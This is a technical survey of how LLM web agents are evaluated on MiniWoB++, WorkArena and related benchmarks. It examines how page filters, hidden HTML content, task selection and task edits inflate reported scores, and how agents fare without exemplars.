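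HTML can take over 100 lines to describe a single form field, as in the "Total Weight (kg)" example in *Building Browser Agents* (2025). Whole pages in WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks on the ServiceNow business platform, are 40,000 to 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. In *Read More, Think More* (2026), Enomoto, Obara and colleagues trace the practice of filtering to early language models, which could not accept inputs that long.

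MiniWoB++ pages are much smaller, but they have to fit in the prompt alongside Synapse's long exemplars. Zheng and colleagues add that irrelevant parts of a page can distract a model even when everything fits.

### Synapse's two kinds of filter

When several pages fit in the prompt, Synapse has the model filter the current page by following examples. The prompt first shows raw sample pages paired with clean versions that people wrote, then the current page, and the model writes a clean version of it in the same style. In the terminal task, this reduces about two dozen lines of HTML to three short lines: the instruction, the command that lists the files, and the names index.rb, media.html and window.gpg. The filter removes a welcome message and the layout code, but the model still has to work out which file to delete.

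When a page is too long for this method, Synapse filters it with code. During development, GPT-4 wrote programs that extract the relevant information from a page, and people reviewed the programs' output on pages from the benchmark. During the test, a weaker model, GPT-3.5, is given these programs as examples and writes one for the current episode. The agent runs the program on the page and passes only its output to the model. If the program fails with an error, the model filters the page without examples.

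### Finding the cheapest flight

Synapse uses both kinds of filter on book-flight. In the Anvik-to-MOT episode from Zheng and colleagues, the first filter replaces the empty search form with a sentence specifying which origin and destination to type and which date to select. The filter also identifies MOT as an airport code and Anvik as not one. It puts MOT in the parentheses that the form requires, a detail the model also gets from the hint in the exemplars.

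The second filter handles the long page of search results. Its prompt describes the whole method: check whether the user wants the cheapest or the shortest flight, loop through all the flights, compare their prices or durations, and put the price of the chosen flight into a sentence with fixed wording. Two complete programs follow. One finds every element of the class "flight", reads the price from its button, and keeps the lowest. The other converts each duration to minutes and returns the price of the shortest flight.

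GPT-3.5's program for this episode matches the supplied program for cheapest flights except for one added full stop. The program reduces the results page to "The price of the cheapest one-way flight is $65." The model then clicks the button labelled "Book flight for $65", a step shown in all five exemplars with other prices.

| Part of the task | What did the work |
|---|---|
| Recognising airport codes and adding parentheses | The first filter, from human-written examples |
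| Filling in the form and searching | The model, from five exemplars |
| Locating the flights and prices in the HTML | The supplied program |
| Comparing the flights | The supplied program |
| Deciding between cheapest and shortest | The model, with one program to copy for each |
| Clicking the right button | The model, copying the price |

The filter therefore did the reading and comparing that make the results page difficult. The human participants had to compare the flights themselves, and Synapse's 100% doesn't show that GPT-3.5 could have done the same.

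The prompt here already contained the names of the page elements and the method for comparing prices. On a page with different element names, the copied program would find no flights. Using code to compare prices is a sensible approach, and an agent that wrote such a program for an unfamiliar airline's page would deserve full credit. A stronger model might manage this during the test, since GPT-4 wrote the original programs without worked examples.

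### How much filtering added to the score

Zheng and colleagues also ran Synapse without filtering. On email-inbox-nl-turk, where the requests are loosely worded, it succeeded in 26 of 50 episodes (52%) without the filter and in all 50 with it, a gap much too large to be chance.

The reason for the gain is less clear. Zheng and colleagues say filtering helps with vague task descriptions and makes room for more exemplars. If the filter restates a vague request in standard wording, it does the part of email-inbox-nl-turk that makes it different from the plain email-inbox task. If it only makes room for exemplars, a model with a larger input limit would gain as much without the filter. Testing the filter with a fixed number of exemplars would separate the two explanations.

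Filtering has a small effect on the headline figure because that figure averages 64 tasks. The gain on email-inbox-nl-turk adds 0.75 percentage points, and book-flight, which Synapse could not solve without filtering, adds about 1.6. Filtering matters more for the claim that Synapse can do difficult tasks that earlier prompted agents had to leave out.

### When the page shows too much

An unfiltered page can also give an agent an unfair advantage. HTML often contains text that the browser doesn't display until the user clicks something. In *A Zero-Shot Language Agent for Computer Control with Structured Reflection*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) examined 13 of the harder MiniWoB++ tasks that should take the user through several screens. In 5 of them, the HTML of a single screen already included content from later ones.

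One example from Li and colleagues is social-media, where some options appear only after the user clicks a "more" button. The HTML lists those options before the click. In another example, click-tab-2, the user has to open tabs to find a particular link. The HTML includes the text of the closed tabs, so an agent can look up the right tab and go straight to it. Li and colleagues point out that this reduces a task with several screens to one screen, and the agent no longer has to explore or recover from opening the wrong tab.

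RCI, AdaPlanner and Synapse all read HTML that includes hidden content. Li and colleagues built their own agent to receive hidden content only after it takes the action that reveals it. They didn't rerun the earlier agents under this restriction, so the size of the advantage remains uncertain. Even with this advantage, RCI scored only 74% on click-tab-2, compared with 97% for the human participants.

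Letting an agent read hidden text is reasonable on real sites that send all their content at once, because the text is already in the page. But many sites fetch the contents of a menu or tab only after a click, and an agent that had never needed to explore would not know how to find them.

The HTML of the text-transform task reveals even more. The user has to type four distorted letters, as in the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The letters are distorted only on the screen; in the HTML that Zheng and colleagues print, each one is ordinary text with an instruction to the browser to slant it. The complete answer appears again as the class of an element named "sol".

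An agent that reads HTML can do this task by copying the letters from the page's code, so its score doesn't measure whether it can read distorted letters. The agents' designers didn't cause this problem. Synapse scored 98%, compared with 86% for people and 92% for Pix2Act, a trained agent that works from the screen's pixels. In the failure that Zheng and colleagues print, the answer was "jrpf" and Synapse typed "jrfp".

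### Filters that don't depend on the task

Some filters can be written without knowing the benchmark's tasks. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) describes a simple one for the accessibility tree, the browser's structured summary of a page for screen readers and similar tools. The filter deletes a piece of text if the label of the element containing it already has the same words, except in places such as headings and paragraphs.

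In *AgentOccam*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) use similar rules in an agent with no exemplars. If a link and the text inside it have the same label, such as "My Account", the filter merges them. It also converts tables and lists to Markdown, a compact text format. They tested these rules on 190 WebArena tasks, one from each group that shared a template. The success rate rose from 30.0% to 34.7% with GPT-4 Turbo and from 24.2% to 30.0% with Gemini 1.5 Flash, although each figure comes from a single run.

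The rules didn't help everywhere. On the 41 tasks in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate fell from 36.6% to 22.0%, while Gemini's rose from 22.0% to 31.7%. Yang and colleagues found that a simplified page sometimes led the agent to overlook an easier solution. General rules can also overfit if designers keep whichever ones raise the benchmark score, but much less than a program written for one results page can.

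Other filters use the instruction but no method prepared for the task. Mind2Web provides a model that ranks a page's elements by relevance, and an earlier agent, MindAct, passed the top 50 to its language model. Zheng and colleagues kept only the top 5 for the current page and the top 3 for each earlier one. Recall, the share of filtered pages that still contain the correct element, fell from 86% to 53%, but the share of steps GPT-3.5 completed correctly rose from 17.4% to 23.0%, averaged over the three test sets.

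Part of that rise may have another cause, because MindAct chose from multiple-choice options and Synapse wrote its actions directly. The shorter list makes each choice easier but often omits the correct element. If the correct element survives 53% of the time, independently at each step, all the elements needed for a five-step task survive only about 4% of the time. The book-flight filter, in contrast, leaves only the correct element.

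*FocusAgent* (2025) has a language model read the goal and the page and return the numbers of the lines worth keeping. This works on any page and doesn't rewrite anything, but selection alone can still solve a task. If a page lists 50 flights and the filter keeps only the line with the cheapest, it has made the comparison for the agent, as Synapse's program did. Here, though, a general model made the choice without a method written for that page.

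### Do newer models still need filters?

Many newer models can read an entire page, and some do better that way. In *Read More, Think More*, Enomoto and colleagues gave agents either the accessibility tree or the much longer HTML on 330 WorkArena tasks. For GPT-5.1, the average input grew from about 6,700 tokens per step to about 56,700. The results for four of the models, with reasoning effort set to high where the model has that setting, were:

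| Model | Accessibility tree | HTML |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 55.8% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 46.7% | 38.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 46.4% | 27.6% |

The HTML included layout details that the accessibility tree lacks, such as which elements lie on top of others. With HTML, GPT-5.1 made fewer clicks that another element blocked, but the weaker gpt-oss-20b more often tried to use elements that didn't exist. A filter can help one model and hurt another, so comparing two models with the same filter may partly measure how well the filter suits each.

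Full pages are still slow and expensive to process. In *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (2026), Enomoto, Obara and colleagues compared 11 ways of handling the page, including leaving it whole. They removed elements from pages to find the smallest set whose loss made an agent fail, then measured each filter's coverage, the share of pages on which it keeps that whole set. Coverage had a rank correlation of 0.89 with success on WorkArena, and measuring it takes far less time than running the agent in full.

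They also used GEPA, the optimiser described earlier, to improve a filtering program, with coverage as the score. The resulting program cut WorkArena pages to 18% of their length and more than halved the time per step. Success fell from 48.5% to 40.9%, but with only 33 tasks the difference could be due to chance. The program keeps buttons, links, form fields and any text that shares a word with the instruction or the agent's earlier actions. It contains nothing about particular tasks, but GEPA developed it on the same 33 task types used in the test, with different seeds, so the result doesn't show how well the program would work on other types of task.

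Enomoto and colleagues conclude that a filter has to be either slow or tuned to its domain to save time without losing much performance. On WorkArena, the values, identifiers and classes of page elements mattered a great deal, while on WebLinx, a benchmark built from real websites, visible text mattered most. This weakens the case for requiring one universal filter, but results from a filter tuned to one website support claims about the agent only on that website.

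### A test for a legitimate filter

Two questions help distinguish filters that make a page readable from filters that do the task: whether the designers could have written the filter without seeing the task, and whether its output singles out the answer the agent was supposed to work out. Containing the answer isn't enough, because if the task is to find the cheapest flight, the raw results page also contains that flight, among many others.

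| Filter | Could be written without seeing the task? | Gives away the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-text rule | Yes | No |
| AgentOccam's page rules | Yes | No |
| *FocusAgent* | Yes | Only if it keeps little else |
| GEPA's program for WorkArena | In principle, but tuned on the same task types | No |
| Synapse's terminal filter | No, it uses human-written examples for the task | No |
| Synapse's filter for flight results | No | Yes |

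If a person had to prepare the filter for the task but the model still chooses the answer, the result supports claims only about tasks that someone has prepared for. With Synapse's terminal filter, for example, the model still chooses the file, but a person had to show it how to clean the page. A filter that selects the answer can still be part of the agent's own ability if the agent produces it during the test from a page that nobody prepared. When a person prepared the filter and it also selects the answer, as in book-flight, the success rate largely measures the designers' solution.

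Researchers can check whether a filter solves the task by hiding the instruction from the model after the filter has run. A model that sees only the price of the cheapest flight and a page of booking buttons can still finish the task, but one that sees only the names of three files can't know which to delete. The check doesn't work for text-transform, because the instruction never changes and the answer is in the raw page. For that task, researchers would have to give the agent an image of the letters instead of the HTML.

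## How do the choice and editing of tasks change the score?

An average on MiniWoB++ depends on which templates the researchers include and on whether they run each one in its original form.

### Which tasks each average covers

CC-Net has a score on all 104 tasks, so it can be used to compare how hard the different sets of tasks are. The last column below averages CC-Net's scores over the tasks that each agent attempted, using the per-task results compiled by Zheng and colleagues and Kim and colleagues. WebGUM is a language model trained on 346,827 web demonstrations.

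| Agent | Tasks | Reported average | CC-Net on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Net | 104 | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Synapse | 64 | 99.2% | 92.8% |
| Pix2Act | 59 | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| WebGUM | 56 | 80.2% | 96.4% |
| RCI | 54 | 90.6% | 93.6% |
| AdaPlanner | 53 | 92.9% | 94.2% |

CC-Net's average ranges from 92.8% to 96.4%, although the agent is the same in every row. Pix2Act's reported average is almost three points higher than CC-Net's, but the two are level on the 59 tasks used to evaluate Pix2Act. *From Pixels to UI Actions* (Shaw, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Pix2Act, avoided this mismatch in tasks by averaging CC-Net's scores over the same 59.

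Task sets of similar size can also differ substantially. Only 31 of RCI's 54 tasks are among Pix2Act's 59. AdaPlanner uses RCI's tasks without text-transform, and Synapse uses RCI's tasks plus ten more. The choice of tasks doesn't explain Synapse's lead over CC-Net, because CC-Net does slightly worse on Synapse's tasks than on the full suite.

### What RCI left out and what it added

Kim and colleagues started from the 56 tasks used to test WebN-T5. They removed five and added three, leaving 54. Their main text gives the number as 55, but their results contain scores for 54.

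The five removed tasks are book-flight, choose-date, choose-date-easy, choose-date-medium and click-pie. Their HTML was too long for the language models, and the version of GPT-3.5 used had a limit of 4,096 tokens. This was a real obstacle, but also a weakness of the agent, because anyone who gave RCI a long page would have run into it. Synapse later scored 100% on three of the five, also with GPT-3.5, so a different scaffold could get around the limit.

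Two of the added tasks are terminal and simple-algebra. Kim and colleagues write that their choice was "determined by the suboptimal performance of CC-Net", because they wanted to show what language models could do where earlier methods struggled. CC-Net scores 0% on terminal and 75% on simple-algebra, and RCI scores 100% on both. On text-transform, the third added task, CC-Net scores 60% and RCI 80%.

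Kim and colleagues were open about demonstrating a new method on tasks that the old one had failed. This is reasonable, but it is a problem when those tasks also count towards an average that readers use to compare the two methods.

### Recalculating RCI's average

RCI's success rates on its 54 tasks add up to 48.92. Counting the five removed tasks as failures leaves that sum unchanged but divides it by 59:

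48.92 / 54 = 90.6%

48.92 / 59 = 82.9%

Scoring an unattempted task as zero is one of several conventions. RCI's average over the 59 tasks would be 82.9% with zeros on the five it didn't attempt and 91.4% with perfect scores on them, so its average must lie in that range. Zero is a fair estimate for RCI as Kim and colleagues built it, since the pages didn't fit. It is harsher when the developers hadn't provided an action the task needed. Applying the convention to all 104 tasks would give RCI 47% and Synapse 61%, partly because neither agent could drag objects. Another option is to compare agents only on the tasks they all attempted.

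The effect of terminal and simple-algebra on the comparison with CC-Net is:

((1.00 − 0.00) + (1.00 − 0.75)) / 54 = 2.3 percentage points

The next table shows how the gap between the two agents depends on the set of tasks. RCI gets zero on the removed tasks in every set that includes them.

| Set of tasks | RCI | CC-Net | CC-Net's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCI's 54 tasks | 90.6% | 93.6% | 3.0 points |
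| Without terminal and simple-algebra (52) | 90.2% | 95.7% | 5.5 points |
| RCI's 54 plus the five removed (59) | 82.9% | 93.7% | 10.8 points |
| The original WebN-T5 set (56) | 82.4% | 96.4% | 14.0 points |

Removing the two added tasks widens the gap by 2.5 points rather than 2.3, because the remaining difference is spread over fewer tasks.

A couple of points can decide which agent scores higher. Kim and colleagues also report an average of 94.0% for a version of RCI that uses GPT-4 on some tasks. They say RCI slightly outperforms, by less than one point, the best earlier agents that combined imitation and reinforcement learning. That comparison appears to use the GPT-4 version, since CC-Net averages 93.6% on the same tasks. Without the terminal and simple-algebra tasks, CC-Net would lead by 95.7% to 93.8%.

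### Shortened and altered tasks

Kim and colleagues also edited six of the tasks they kept, again because of the models' input limit. They restricted three social-media tasks and three email tasks to between three and six posts or emails each. They didn't rename the tasks, so a reader comparing scores by name wouldn't notice the change.

Li and colleagues measured how much the length of the list can affect success. They ran their own agent, which had no exemplars, on social-media-all, a task that can show more than a dozen posts. It succeeded in 80% of episodes with fewer than ten posts and 40% of those with ten or more. Each group had only 20 episodes, but a gap this large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time if length made no difference.

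Length mattered much less on a simpler page. In click-checkboxes, success fell only from 100% to 90% when the task required ten or more actions. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to page structure, since each checkbox is a single line of text, while each post has several buttons that are easy to confuse.

These results don't show how much the edits helped RCI, which used a different model and had exemplars. RCI beats CC-Net on all three social-media tasks, by 5 to 25 points, which raises its average by 0.7 points relative to CC-Net's. The shorter lists may explain some of this advantage. If full-length lists had halved RCI's success rate on all six edited tasks, its average would have been 5.4 points lower.

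Zheng and colleagues followed RCI's configuration of the environment, so the same limits probably apply to Synapse's scores.

Shaw and colleagues used versions without animations for five tasks, including choose-date and use-autocomplete, because their agent could otherwise observe the page before an action had taken effect. Zheng and colleagues list the scores from these versions under the ordinary task names, so one row of their results can include agents tested on different versions of a task.

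In some tasks, CC-Net chose the text to type from a list supplied by the environment, whereas RCI had to write the text itself. Shaw and colleagues report that CC-Net's scores fall by about 10% without this help. Kim and colleagues consider the version without the list the appropriate comparison, and report that RCI outperforms it by 6%.

### When is it reasonable to leave a task out?

Some tasks are a poor test of a particular kind of agent. Li and colleagues used only 43 tasks. They excluded enter-date and enter-time because their agent lacked suitable actions for them, and they also excluded tasks that need vision, such as counting shapes on the screen. Their agent reads text, and they argue that even if a language model can solve a visual task, the success "does not generalize". Synapse, for example, scored 90% on count-shape by reading the HTML, which wouldn't help it count objects in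 a photograph.

They also left out terminal, the task that Kim and colleagues had added to show what a language model could do. The simulated terminal accepts very few commands, and in early experiments their model tended to try more sophisticated ones. This is a fair criticism of the task, because those commands might well work in a real terminal. But leaving it out also removed a task that was difficult for their agent and that other agents solved with prompt examples showing which commands to use.

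The reason for an exclusion matters more than the number of tasks excluded, because removing a broken task gives no agent an advantage. In *AndroidWorld*, Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues (2024) adapted 92 MiniWoB++ tasks to a phone and gave a reason for each task they left out. In drag-cube, for instance, dragging the cube scrolls the screen and moves the task out of view. They also completed every remaining task by hand to confirm that it was possible.

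Researchers also exclude tasks that their own agent can't handle. The agent in *CAAP* (2024) works from screenshots, and its developers selected 73 tasks that its visual module could handle. They left out tasks that depend on colour because they hadn't trained the module to recognise it. *Cracking the Code of Action* (2025) excluded every task that involves entering text and removed typing from the agent's actions. Both choices are reasonable for studying a method, but the second leaves out much of what people do on the web, including logging in and writing emails.

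Choosing a subset of tasks can change an agent's average score even when the choice isn't based on scores. Shaw and colleagues chose their 59 tasks by whether they could convert the human demonstrations and actions to their own format, "*not* based on model performance". For simplicity, they left out tasks that involve scrolling, such as book-flight and email-inbox. The version of CC-Net trained only by imitation, which they had no reason to favour, averages 30.5% on all 104 tasks but 38.7% on these 59.

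### Fixed task sets in current toolkits

Newer toolkits make it easier for researchers to run the same tasks. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) describes a common interface for several web benchmarks. BrowserGym's version of MiniWoB++ has 125 templates. The experiments used five seeds of each, for 625 episodes of at most ten steps each. BrowserGym recommends settings for each benchmark but doesn't enforce them.

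With these settings, the general-purpose BrowserGym agent scored 69.8% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 63.8% with GPT-4o in late 2024. Both figures are far below the averages reported for prompted agents in 2023 with older models. The larger set of tasks may account for part of the difference, but the comparison can't isolate its effect because the agent also took one action at a time, had a strict step limit, and used the same general prompt design across benchmarks.

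EvalScope runs these tasks through BrowserGym, but its *MiniWoB* guide describes settings that let users limit a run to a chosen number of tasks or change the step limit. The guide warns against comparing results from such runs, or from the one-episode default, with results from the full schedule of five episodes per task.

The default also gives a less precise score. For an agent that succeeds about 70% of the time, the standard error is about 4 points, compared with the 1.8 points that Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues report for 625 episodes.

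## How well do agents do with no exemplars?

In 2023, RCI, AdaPlanner and Synapse all relied on exemplars, but Li and colleagues ran an agent without any. It used PaLM 2, a Google language model, with the same instructions for all 43 MiniWoB++ tasks they tested. They designed the prompt using episodes with seeds 0 to 10, then tested it on 25 other episodes of each task, starting at seed 1000. Comparing its scores with the other agents' gives a rough measure of how much exemplars helped.

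### One plan per screen

RCI plans the whole task from the starting page and then revises each action as it goes. The trouble with this, according to Li and colleagues, is that the model has to plan for pages it hasn't seen, and usually needs exemplars to do it well. Their agent plans only for the current screen:

1. The program reduces the page to a short list of elements, with each one's text, attributes and rough position on a 3×3 grid.
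2. The model writes every action it can carry out on this screen, such as typing a name, typing a password and clicking "Login".
3. The program performs these actions without consulting the model again.
4. If a new screen appears, the model receives it with a plain-language summary of the actions so far, and writes another plan.

Because the agent plans several actions per call, its successful first attempts on click-checkboxes-large took 24 planning calls in total. Planning one action at a time would have taken 234.

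When an attempt fails, the agent can try the same episode again. The model reads a record of its actions and a short statement of the problem, for example that the page didn't change or that the actions didn't achieve the goal. It then names its earliest mistake and suggests a replacement action. On the next attempt, the program repeats the actions before the mistake and then performs the replacement.

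The program also stops the model from clicking a wrong element again. It removes that element's reference number from the page description, so the model can still read the element but can't click it. If a page has three tabs, two failed choices would leave only one tab to click. Li and colleagues found that this restriction and their way of storing corrections both helped on five difficult tasks.

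### Results by difficulty

Li and colleagues sorted the tasks by the number of actions and screens they require. Each row of the table compares their agent with the others on the tasks that the agents in that row shared.

| Type of task | Tasks | Zero-shot, first try | Zero-shot, with retries | RCI | AdaPlanner | CC-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 10 | 96.4% | 99.6% (up to 3 tries) | 99.8% | – | – |
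| Several actions on one screen | 16 | 95.3% | 97.3% (up to 3 tries) | 96.1% | 96.5% | 95.1% |
| Several screens | 11 | 73.5% | 87.3% (up to 5 tries) | 85.8% | 89.7% | 97.2% |

On the ten one-action tasks, the agent scored 100% on nine and 64% on click-widget. The whole shortfall comes from one template, in which the instruction can ask for a "text" widget but a text box doesn't count as one. An exemplar would show the model what "text" means in that template, which is of no use anywhere else.

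Exemplars made no measurable difference on tasks that take several actions on one screen. The zero-shot agent's score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so it can't be distinguished from RCI's or AdaPlanner's. These tasks include logging in, reading a table and ticking a list of checkboxes, and PaLM 2 could do most of them from the instruction alone.

On the multi-screen tasks, RCI leads the zero-shot agent by 12.3 points and AdaPlanner leads it by 16.2, gaps too large to be chance. Exemplars probably explain part of this, since an agent that can't see the next screen benefits from being shown what is on it. On the search-engine task, for example, the zero-shot agent succeeded in only 20% of episodes on its first try, whereas AdaPlanner had a formula for finding the right page of results.

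But RCI also had two other advantages: it used GPT-3.5 rather than PaLM 2, and it could read text in the HTML that the screen didn't yet show. Access to this hidden text matters most in the two click-tab-2 tasks. The zero-shot agent scored 44% on the standard version and 32% on the hard one, while RCI scored 74% and 76%. These two tasks account for more than half of RCI's lead, and without them the lead would shrink from 12.3 points to 6.9.

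Some tasks also remained difficult even with exemplars. Kim and colleagues report that RCI did poorly on several tasks, including search-engine and use-autocomplete, because these tasks require long plans or multi-step reasoning. On use-autocomplete, the zero-shot agent scored 72% on its first try, ahead of RCI's 58%.

In 2023, the zero-shot agent succeeded with no exemplars in 88.0% of episodes on the first try and 94.5% within five tries, averaged over the 43 selected MiniWoB++ tasks. The selection was favourable, since it left out tasks such as book-flight, which Li and colleagues describe as still a significant challenge for a zero-shot agent.

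### Are the retries a fair comparison?

With five tries, the zero-shot agent slightly overtakes RCI on the multi-screen tasks. Its success rate on search-engine, for example, rises from 20% to 72%. However, the agent tries again only because the benchmark reports that it failed.

A deployed agent often gets no such report. It can detect that a click had no effect or that it has returned to an earlier page, and Li and colleagues use both signals. But if it forwards the wrong email, the page looks much the same as if it had forwarded the right one. It also can't restart the episode, because the email has already been sent. RCI criticises its own plan before acting, without knowing whether the plan would succeed, so it is fairer to compare it with the zero-shot agent's first try.

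Retries suit tasks where a program can check the result and a mistake does no harm, such as searching a catalogue for a product code.

### Zero-shot doesn't mean unseen

Li and colleagues tested their agent on new episodes, but they had designed its prompt using the same templates. The tasks were therefore zero-shot but not held out, and a prompt with no exemplars can still contain knowledge of the benchmark.

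Their general instructions tell the model to hold down the Ctrl key when it selects several items. The click-scroll-list task requires this, and the agent scored 100% on it. *JEF-Hinter* (Nekoei, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent without this advice fails the task because it clicks the items one after another, and each click clears the last selection. The instructions also explain how to use the arrow keys in a drop-down list. Both pieces of advice work on ordinary websites too, so they are much less specialised than RCI's fixed mapping of exemplars to tasks. The prompt for retries is slightly less general, because it includes the name of the task.

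Researchers who train agents sometimes test them separately on new episodes of the training tasks and on tasks left out of training. Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) did this in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*. They trained a small Llama model to imitate a larger one and then used reinforcement learning. Combining the two methods improved results by over 30% on both tests.

### Exemplars that the agent makes for itself

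A human-written exemplar combines the right format, a strategy and facts about the page. *BAGEL* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2024) helps to separate these, because its agent produces its own exemplars by exploring, without human solutions or the benchmark's reward.

The method starts with a language model taking actions on a page with no instruction, for example by clicking around a calendar. The model then reads the trajectory and writes an instruction that would fit it, such as a request to choose a certain date. Next, it tries to carry out that instruction from the start, which gives a cleaner trajectory, and writes a new instruction for the result. This repeats for at most five rounds, and the program keeps the trajectory and instruction if the model judges that they match. At test time, the agent receives the stored examples whose instructions are most similar to its own.

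Murty and colleagues started with 55 tasks that earlier researchers had used and kept the ten on which their zero-shot agent, also built on PaLM 2, did worst. The average score on these ten, over 50 episodes each, was:

| Exemplars in the prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.8 |
| From exploration, labelled once | 53.0 |
| From exploration, with repeated rounds | 61.0 |
| From instructions guessed from the starting page, with repeated rounds | 56.0 |

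The best version gained 14.2 points. Gains were largest, at about 20 points, on choose-date, tic-tac-toe and use-autocomplete. Murty and colleagues attribute these gains to knowledge of how the page behaves. A model can't predict whether a date box accepts typing or needs clicks in a calendar, but one attempt is enough to find out. The drop in the agent's invalid actions, from 1.3 to 0.1 per episode on choose-date and from 3.0 to 0.6 on book-flight, supports this explanation.

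So an agent could collect some of the information in human exemplars for itself in a few minutes on the site. This makes exemplars seem more practical, since a company could let its agent explore new software overnight. But it doesn't make the resulting score more general, because the agent explored the same templates on which it was tested and would have to explore again on a different site.

Exploration also helped little on some tasks. On book-flight, the score rose only from 5% to 15%, while Synapse, with human-written exemplars and page filters, scored 100%. All of the explored examples for this task were for December flights, although the test dates were spread more widely. On search-engine, the gain was about 5 points, because the agent never learned from the examples how to work out which page holds the ninth result. When people removed the examples whose trajectories didn't achieve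 their instructions, the average over the ten tasks rose by another 7 points, about half the gain from exploration itself.

Most tasks had little room for such gains. If the exemplars had no effect on the other 45 tasks, a 14.2-point average gain on ten tasks would raise the average over all 55 by only 2.6 points.

### Newer models without exemplars

BrowserGym's general-purpose agent, which scored 69.8% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024, can be used to compare newer models. Its prompt includes an example of how to format an answer, but no solutions to MiniWoB++ tasks. In *new-results*, the Hugging Face user jaiswala submitted scores for six more models, from runs dated August 2025, to the BrowserGym leaderboard. The table shows them alongside scores on the second level of WorkArena, where a typical task is to filter a list of expenses and delete the duplicates.

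| Model | MiniWoB++ | WorkArena, level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 69.8% | 39.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5 | 71.5% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.0% | 47.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.4% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 64.8% | 3.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64.0% | 2.6% |

The models' scores differ little on MiniWoB++. GPT-5 beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 1.7 points there, less than the standard error of the difference, but leads by 30 points on WorkArena. GPT-5-nano is within seven points of GPT-5 on MiniWoB++ but almost never completes the WorkArena tasks.

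These scores don't mean that GPT-5 is worse at web tasks than PaLM 2 was in 2023, because Li and colleagues had removed the tasks that didn't suit a text-only agent, while BrowserGym's average covers 125 templates. A plateau near 70% across models of such different ability suggests that many of the remaining failures come from the test setup. The agent sees only text and has at most ten steps. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues left out screenshots because they considered them unnecessary for these tasks, but a few of the tasks, such as count-shape and grid-coordinate, depend on vision.

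Dragging may be another obstacle. In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-weight agents on a miniature web of 65 connected sites. Tasks with dragging and other gestures were consistently the hardest, and no agent solved more than 24% of them. Those tasks and models were different, so confirming the explanation would require scores for each MiniWoB++ template. Exemplars can't help much if the agent lacks the image or the action that a task requires.

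### Do exemplars still matter?

Nekoei and colleagues come close to testing this with GPT-5. They had an agent attempt five episodes of each MiniWoB++ task, and a language model turned the successes and failures into short hints. The agent then attempted new episodes with hints from the same task. These hints resemble the comments in RCI's exemplars, except that a model wrote them.

| Help given to GPT-5 | MiniWoB++ | WorkArena, level 1 |
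|---|---|---|
| None | 71.5% | 66.1% |
| Hints from one complete trajectory | 71.8% | 71.5% |
| Hints from the key steps of two trajectories | 73.9% | 77.0% |

The best hints added 2.4 points on MiniWoB++. With BrowserGym's usual 625 episodes, the standard error of that difference would be about 2.5 points, so the gain could be noise. The 10.9-point gain on WorkArena is much too large to be noise. GPT-5 apparently needs little help with MiniWoB++'s simple pages, but still benefits from being told which ServiceNow menus to open and which search box to use. When Nekoei and colleagues removed all hints from the task being tested, hints from other WorkArena tasks still helped. They didn't report this test for MiniWoB++.

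Hints are shorter than full exemplars and contain less of the solution. A closer test would run a recent model on the same episodes with and without Synapse's trajectories. The trajectories might not help. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated robot in 34 tasks, with ten layouts of each. It succeeded in 22.9% of attempts with no demonstration, 17.9% with a demonstration in images and 12.9% with one in text. With the image demonstrations, 31 failures became successes and 48 successes became failures. Chance would produce a split this uneven about 7% of the time, but the drop with text is larger. Moving a robot arm is very different from completing a web form, so these results are only a reason to check whether exemplars help a strong model.

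The MiniWoB++ scores above are more than a year old, and stronger models have since replaced all the models tested. Researchers now tend to use the suite as an easy first stage. *LifeMem* (2026), for example, pairs it with the more realistic Mind2Web to study whether agents can reuse experience from simple pages on harder ones. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) tests newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol, using BrowserGym's general-purpose agent among others. Its websites are more demanding and also require agents to work with audio and video.

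## What happens when the tasks or websites change?

If a prompt has overfitted to MiniWoB++, the agent should do much worse when a task changes in ways that the prompt's examples don't cover. Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues tested this in *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (2023) by joining familiar tasks into longer ones. They ran RCI, AdaPlanner and Synapse on the new tasks, along with three agents trained on the original tasks.

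### Joining familiar tasks together

The CompWoB benchmark has 50 tasks, each combining two to eight MiniWoB++ tasks. One asks the agent to tick certain checkboxes, enter a password and close a dialog box, much like logging in to an online bank. Each combined task joins the original instructions with "and then", and an episode counts as a success only if the agent completes every part. In five of the tasks, the page also changes partway through, for example from a login form to an email inbox.

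To try to keep the new tasks solvable, Furuta and colleagues sorted 65 MiniWoB++ tasks by the average success rate of earlier agents, drew parts at random from the easiest group, and discarded unrealistic combinations. Only ten of the 50 new tasks include a part of medium difficulty. The combined tasks take about seven steps on average, compared with fewer than four for the originals, and their instructions are over four times as long.

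No agent received an exemplar or any training on a joined task. RCI's prompt contained its original exemplars for the first two parts. AdaPlanner's contained exemplars only for the parts its designers had written them for. Synapse was harder to adapt because its designers had chosen separately for each task among seven ways of rewriting the input. Furuta and colleagues therefore ran it once with the exemplars for the first part and once with those for the second, instead of merging the prompts, and kept the better score on each task.

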